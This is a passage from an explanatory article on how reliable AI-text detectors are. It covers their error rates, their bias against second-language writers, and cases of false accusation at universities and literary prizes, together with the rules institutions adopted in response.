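|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 articles | 2.0% | 0.7% | – |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | – |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | Application essays | 0% to 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.3% | – |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | – | – |

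Most of these rates are below the 1% in the invented example. Pangram's 2.0% comes from only three articles. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors in Epoch AI's test were on fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages. The figures from Jabarian and Imas use a cut-off score of 0.5. For their main results, they chose cut-offs to suit the same passages they were testing, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are.

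Not every detector performs as well as the commercial ones. At the same cut-off, an open detector trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human-written passages as AI-written.

Detectors make more errors on short texts. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero missed 44% of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, though there appear to have been only nine such passages, judging by the reported percentages.

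For longer AI texts, the miss rate depends on how the user prompted the model. When Epoch AI gave three models from 2026 a simple request, each detector missed at most 1% of the results. On a second set, which Epoch AI designed to be harder to recognise, they missed many more, especially in scientific writing:

| Share of the harder AI texts missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
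| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| All texts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| All texts by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| All texts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 14% | 14% |

A "human" verdict is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a scientific text. Developers have since released models that write differently, and this test doesn't cover them.

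A low false positive rate per text can also add up for one person. If a detector wrongly flags each text with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that it flags at least one of a person's $n$ texts is $1-(1-f)^n$. Applicants in Isley's study submitted at least five essays each. With GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.3% per essay for 2022, the formula gives about 1.5% per applicant for five essays, and the measured figure was 1.4%. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a student with 20 assignments would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

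How a university treats uncertain results matters even more. Pangram and GPTZero label a text "mixed" if they class it as partly AI-written. For applicants from 2022, Pangram's false positive rate was 0.5% when Isley and colleagues counted only the "AI" label and 11.9% when they also counted "mixed".

Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram staff, compares GPTZero's verdicts with Pangram's on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 human. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero labelled 10 AI-written or mixed. The comparison can't show which detector was right.

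### Writers using a second language

The best-known evidence of bias is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. A later account of the work, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives an average false positive rate of 61% for the TOEFL essays. The average for the American essays was 5%. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

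Liang and colleagues blamed the gap on predictability. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which a language model can predict more easily, and the essays that all seven detectors flagged were especially predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary in the American students' essays, the detectors flagged more of them. The two groups also differed in age and task, so language background may not explain the whole gap.

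Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the 2023 average, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with predictability, so Liang's explanation doesn't seem to apply to this detector, and the cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

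In Czech, the same detector showed no consistent bias. It flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren. Among advanced writers, it flagged 3.5% of native essays and no non-native ones. Non-native Czech was less predictable than native Czech, probably because learners often make grammatical errors in a language with so many word endings. Whether a detector is biased against non-native writers may therefore depend on the language.

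Evidence on the leading detectors is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no difference in GPTZero's false positives between domestic and international applicants, or for those who had taken a language test. But the reported rates imply that GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants from before ChatGPT, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The applicants were also applying to a competitive master's programme, so their English may be better than many students'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words. The same paper found only anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

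Free detectors can still mistake non-native writers' work for AI-written text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show how much of the error comes from bias against non-native writers. One author works for the editing company.

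Park and colleagues could, however, compare each manuscript with its human-edited version. Editing raised the false positive rate of the Fast-DetectGPT detector from 25% to 32% and lowered the MAGE detector's from 17% to 8%. The author and content stayed the same, so these detectors were partly measuring how polished the writing was.

### Texts that a person drafts and a model edits

Many texts have no single author. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts and write new ones from the full articles. The table shows how often the detectors flagged each kind.

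| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–15, improved by Gemini | 64% | 38% |
| 2013–15, newly written by Gemini | 97% | 84% |
| 2023–25, original | 15% | 9% |
| 2023–25, improved by Gemini | 80% | 49% |
| 2023–25, newly written by Gemini | 97% | 85% |

The flags on the improved abstracts are correct by GPTZero's own definition of "AI" text, which includes human writing that AI has rewritten. But a university that permits help with language and forbids only ghostwriting would accuse many students who had followed its rules if it relied on these flags. The test may overstate the risk for light corrections, because Gemini was told to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which goes beyond fixing grammar.

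The flags on recent originals are also hard to interpret because they could reflect either a field's style or undeclared AI use. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long and academic words. However, neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so the field's style alone probably doesn't explain the 27%. Undeclared AI use is a more likely cause, though the study can't confirm it.

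*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram labelled as "human" 74.7% of peer reviews that people wrote and AI then polished, while GPTZero gave that label to only 10.5%. Pangram was the stricter detector on abstracts but the more lenient one here, so neither is reliably the safer choice for edited text. Short passages and frequent changes of author make detection harder still, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

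### Grounds for an inquiry

Wikipedia's volunteers deal with suspected AI text every day, and their guide to its signs warns that the signs are not proof. Its introduction, quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), describes the list as "not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation" and adds, "Not all text featuring the following indicators is AI-generated". The guide explains that models learned from human writing, including that of Wikipedia's editors. The list is also specific to Wikipedia, and its signs involving punctuation and formatting may not apply elsewhere.

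In a 2026 copy of Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, only the most objective signs can justify deleting a page without discussion. The others are "not sufficient on their own". The guide also advises editors not to rely solely on detectors. An earlier copy describes the patterns as "only potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself". These signs can lead an editor to more serious faults, which the editor should fix or report.

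Style is most useful for deciding which texts to check. An editor who notices a suspicious phrase can check whether the cited sources exist and support the text, which matters whoever wrote it. Even a weak tell can help decide where to look first. In the university example, checking only the essays with the invented tell narrows 10,000 essays to 2,400, which still include 60% of the AI-written ones. A good detector does far better, particularly where AI use is common. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with an average of 0.8% before ChatGPT. If its false positive rate is still 0.8%, fewer than one in 100 of the flagged applicants were flagged wrongly.

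Even so, a low average error rate can't establish whether a particular student used AI. A plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, which anyone can compare with the essay. An AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, so the student has nothing specific to answer. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that a student disputing an accusation may point to a second detector that disagrees. Expert readers can at least explain what made them suspicious, such as the word "crucial", but a person may have used that word for ordinary reasons.

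An inquiry therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on style. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and declared AI use, and asking the author to explain the work. If such checks cleared 80% of the 90 innocent authors whom the detector flagged in the university example, and wrongly cleared 10% of the 900 guilty ones, the university would accuse 828 people, 18 of them innocent. The 80% and 10% rates are also invented.

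## False accusations and what they cost

In the summer of 2025, a Reddit user accused Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, Oregon, of using ChatGPT to write Stumptown Savings, his newsletter about local grocery deals. The newsletter is his full-time job, and he visits the stores himself. Vance told 99% Invisible that the accuser's evidence was "extra long em dashes" that a normal keyboard supposedly can't produce.

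A shortcut or autocorrect can produce the dash, and Vance had a reason to use it, since it makes the price stand out in an entry such as "canned tuna, select varieties—two for six". The podcast mentions no lost subscribers, so the known harm is an argument with a stranger and hurt pride. But Reddit offers no way to clear a writer's name, and anyone who read the accusation may still believe it.

### Schooled English that sounds like a chatbot

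In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang' describes the reply to a proposal he had worked on for days. The reader called it a solid base but asked him to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT.

Olang' agrees that his prose resembles a chatbot's. He traces this to the exam Kenyan children took at the end of primary school, in which a 40-minute composition could decide which secondary school they went to. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, to use "wow words" from memorised lists and to link every paragraph to the next. He says "furthermore", "not only X, but also Y" and points in threes are normal in Kenyan classrooms and offices.

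This is one man's recollection and doesn't measure how Kenyans write, but it explains how someone could pick up several supposed signs of AI writing without using a chatbot. The explanation doesn't depend on the theory that African raters passed their English on to ChatGPT. Olang' thinks the models learned from the same kind of formal text that his teachers admired. He was asked to redo finished work, and because the accusation rested on an impression, he had no score to dispute.

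### Thousands of referrals at one university

A formal accusation can hold up a degree or a career. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents from Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI.

One of the students, a 22-year-old called Madeleine, was on her final nursing placement and applying for graduate jobs when the university emailed her. The university took six months to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate position.

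Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism and AI, highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. The student supplied dozens of pages in defence. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

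Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that the university had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. Emails and documents the ABC obtained suggest staff regularly relied on the score alone. Broadley conceded that investigations had sometimes been too slow and said the university regretted the effect on some students.

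She also called the ABC's figures "substantially overstated", and the published numbers are inconsistent. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. Broadley says AI was involved in about half of confirmed breaches, so there could be at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches in total. She also says about a quarter of referrals were dismissed, which would be 1,500. More than half of the referrals therefore have no stated outcome. Some AI referrals may have ended as findings of another offence, or the ABC's total may be too high. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

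### A court ruling after a score of 100%

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University, near New York City, submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam. He has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated, and Oelze wrote that it "does not carry the voice that I associate with Orion (or any college student)", according to Newsday.

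Newby denied the accusation and submitted results from two other detectors, which had both classed the essay as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer found against him, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and then rejected his appeal. The workshop was a light penalty, but a second finding could have led to expulsion, so his family sued.

On 28 January 2026 a state judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from his record. She criticised several parts of the process:

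- Oelze had emailed Newby after the finding to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and had not used AI. One could take this as simple advice on how to appeal, but Marber held that, at a minimum, it undermined the accusation.
- The university's rules promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one.
- The integrity officer did not consider the two contrary detector results.
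- The same officer decided both the case and the appeal.

The email shows how an accusation can become a finding without anyone weighing the evidence. The officer notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible, but Oelze thought he had only asked the office to look into the accusation. The officer later wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found its evidence sufficient.

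Marber did not rule on whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not. A New York court reviewing discipline at a private university decides only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. The two contrary scores were weak evidence because detectors differ so much in quality, but an officer who accepts one detector's score needs a reason to ignore two others.

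Newby waited 14 months for the ruling, and his mother told Newsday the family had spent six figures on legal costs. He had also asked the court to make Adelphi repay tuition, fees and costs. The order does not mention repayment, and it denies every request it does not specifically address.

### Two literary prizes and a detector

Literary prize organisers have had to weigh similar evidence in public. In May 2026 the magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI. The evidence was "syntactical tics" and a detector's verdict, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Scroll.in reports that a researcher at Pangram then said two more of the five stories appeared to be mostly or entirely AI-written. The writers rejected the accusations.

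The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. Farook writes in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation interviewed all the winners and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It did not run the stories through detectors because of concerns about ownership and consent. It cleared all five writers, and Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

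Granta had published the prize's regional winners since 2012, but its board still ended all such partnerships "for the sake of our own editorial integrity". While the Foundation was investigating, Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), had written of possible AI plagiarism that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know".

In October, days after the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost his entire story. Mutsaka (2026) notes in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that the exception was a passage from someone else's poem. The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and confirmed the award a month later. Investigators from inside and outside the organisation interviewed those involved and used drafts and timestamps to establish that Kundizeza had worked on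 the story for 27 hours. He told NPR that some people still believe Pangram's score (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026).

The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous Caine winners as human. Such a comparison is harder to dismiss than a list of tics. In the Commonwealth case, the Pangram researcher said that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. There were about 65 of those, at five a year since 2012, so Pangram's false positive rate on such stories is probably below 5%. Even at 5%, the chance of wrongly flagging three or more of five human stories would be about one in 900, if the errors were independent.

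Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that a model wrote the stories. Nearly all the earlier winners wrote before chatbots were common and could not have picked up habits from them. The false positive rate could be higher for people writing now, and the published tests would not reveal this because they mostly use older text. The investigators also had drafts and interviews that Pangram's users lacked. But they were working for the organisations that had awarded the prizes, and outsiders can't check the drafts.

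### Who faces accusations, and how often

No one has a reliable count of false accusations. Universities keep misconduct cases confidential, and their totals mix AI cases with other offences. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to guilt, because a university may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of proof or uphold one against an innocent student who gave up. Accusations like those against Vance and Olang' leave no official record.

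UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes the best available survey, which is small. In 2024, researchers asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation of any kind, and only 22 (2.9%) had. More than half of them reported extremely severe anxiety during the process, a level typical of the top 2% of the population, and half reported severe symptoms of depression.

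The researchers are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause. But the students were recalling how they had felt, and the researchers had no scores from before the investigations. The survey also doesn't separate AI cases from plagiarism cases, or innocent students from guilty ones. A disproportionate share of the accused students did not speak English as their first language. This could be because they were falsely accused more often, were watched more closely, or broke the rules more often.

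NPR notes that the writers accused of using AI in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite. They include Nazir, Kundizeza and the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, who denies using AI. The organisers of France's Prix Goncourt removed his book from their longlist in September after an investigation. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism.

Bias could come from the detector or from people's choice of what to check. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram found no false positives for non-native writers, which is evidence against bias in that detector. The second possibility remains untested. Comparing Kundizeza's story with those of earlier Caine winners controls for some features of African fiction, but it can't show whether journalists check African prizes more readily than others. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, also objects that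 whoever ran the past Commonwealth winners through Pangram did so without the writers' express permission.

### How suspicion changes writing and teaching

False accusations also affect people who have never faced one. Some writers now avoid em dashes. Cocogun, a creative agency in Sydney, offered them a substitute called the "am dash", a bar with a curl at each end that writers can type after installing one of two fonts. The agency told 99% Invisible that people had downloaded the fonts thousands of times since May 2025. The mark is partly a joke, and a model could learn it if it became popular.

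A more practical defence for students is to keep evidence of their work. A student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand got an automatic C- after software flagged an assignment as 100% AI, according to Canta's *Reliability of AI checking software called into question by students*. She had saved her planning notes and could show her tutor how she had done the work. Students who plan in their heads or delete old drafts have less to show, though they are no more likely to be guilty.

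Such demands strain relations between students and staff. "They're not police," the paramedic student said of ACU's officers. Newby told Newsday that at first he thought he would be arrested. ACU staff complained too, telling the ABC that the university had left them to deal with AI without the necessary knowledge or resources.

In the summer of 2026 the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers scan posts with Pangram, a policy one critic called "guilty until proven human". In *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?*, a writer complains that their entirely original work was scored as 60% AI. The same article quotes Tony Stubblebine, who runs the rival platform Medium, as arguing that detectors harm only honest writers, because dishonest ones run their text through "humanizers", programs that disguise AI prose. His claim that detectors don't work is too sweeping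 for the best of them, but he is right that honest writers have no reason to use humanizers.

### When the suspicion is right

Some suspicions prove correct. In the year to August 2026, journalists who had written for outlets including the New York Times and Fortune admitted to using generative AI, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) credits the detector Pangram with exposing AI use at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and with helping to end a lucrative book deal. An admission is stronger evidence than any detector score, though it may not show how much of the text a model wrote.

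For editors and publishers, undetected AI text is mainly a problem of trust. Chris Best, co-founder of Substack, argues that readers who have to wonder whether a text is real stop trusting authors in general, which threatens the income of people who write their own work. CJR also cites a University of Maryland study in which Pangram found AI text in more than 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025.

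In a survey that Newsday cites, 90% of professors expected AI to harm students' critical thinking and 73% had dealt with integrity cases involving AI. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, says avoiding false accusations is essential because certainty is rarely possible. He also warns that it would be "very counterproductive" if students concluded they could use AI to get top marks without facing consequences.

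Turnitin flagged some AI use in 53.6% of the work that Australian students submitted between October 2025 and April 2026, and classified 10% of submissions as more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These figures include any false positives, as well as AI use that teachers had allowed.

Some teachers have tested a detector before trusting it. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on seven years of reading responses from his own course, and it rated all 278 of the pre-ChatGPT responses he sampled as human. The true error rate on that assignment could still be about 1%, but he has better grounds for acting on a flag than a teacher who relies on a company's general claims.

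A false accusation can do serious harm to one person, while a missed AI essay does a little harm to many, including classmates who did the work themselves and employers who rely on the grade. Counting the errors of each kind therefore doesn't show which policy does less harm.

### Rules on evidence and appeal

The most common safeguard is a rule that a detector score can't be the only evidence. Turnitin advises its customers to follow this rule, and the Authors Guild, which represents writers in the US, warns against accusing an author on a detector's result alone. The ACU documents suggest that staff did not always follow it. Such a rule might not have protected Newby, because Oelze also cited the essay's voice. A detector score and a teacher's sense of voice come from the same prose, so they aren't independent evidence.

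Colleges can also stop using detectors, as a growing number have done. ACU dropped Turnitin's AI tool in March 2025, more than a year after it learned of problems, according to internal documents. Accusations continued, and in September a student posted in disbelief about being accused of using AI to produce a patient's heart rate.

The Newby ruling has drawn attention to appeals. *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, a note for private schools from the law firm LCW, advises that someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. This protects against officials' reluctance to reverse their own decisions, but a new official who trusts the same detector score may repeat the mistake.

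Interviews and drafts give better evidence, and both literary prizes relied on them, but they take time. If each of ACU's 6,000 reported referrals needed just three hours of staff time, the total would be 18,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. The university had already blamed its delays on a shortage of staff.

The Caine Prize now requires AI declarations from publishers that submit stories and from all shortlisted writers, and it is introducing a policy on AI use. Declarations make the rules clear but do little to settle a dispute. Lovelace's *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* reports that all five Commonwealth winners had personally stated that they used no AI, but their critics were not persuaded.

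CJR reports that Claude now adds a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-made. A watermark could confirm that a passage came from Claude without relying on its style. A missing watermark would not prove that a person wrote the passage, since it could have come from another model.

No institution discussed here appears to have published figures on wrongful findings before and after it changed its rules. Some universities are changing the assignments instead. The University of Sydney uses a "two-lane" system that allows AI in certain assessments, so students have no reason to hide their use of it there. Elsewhere, professors have students write in class with pencil and paper or answer questions aloud. A supervised exam gives little reason to accuse a student based on style, but it can't test whether the student can research and revise an essay over several weeks.
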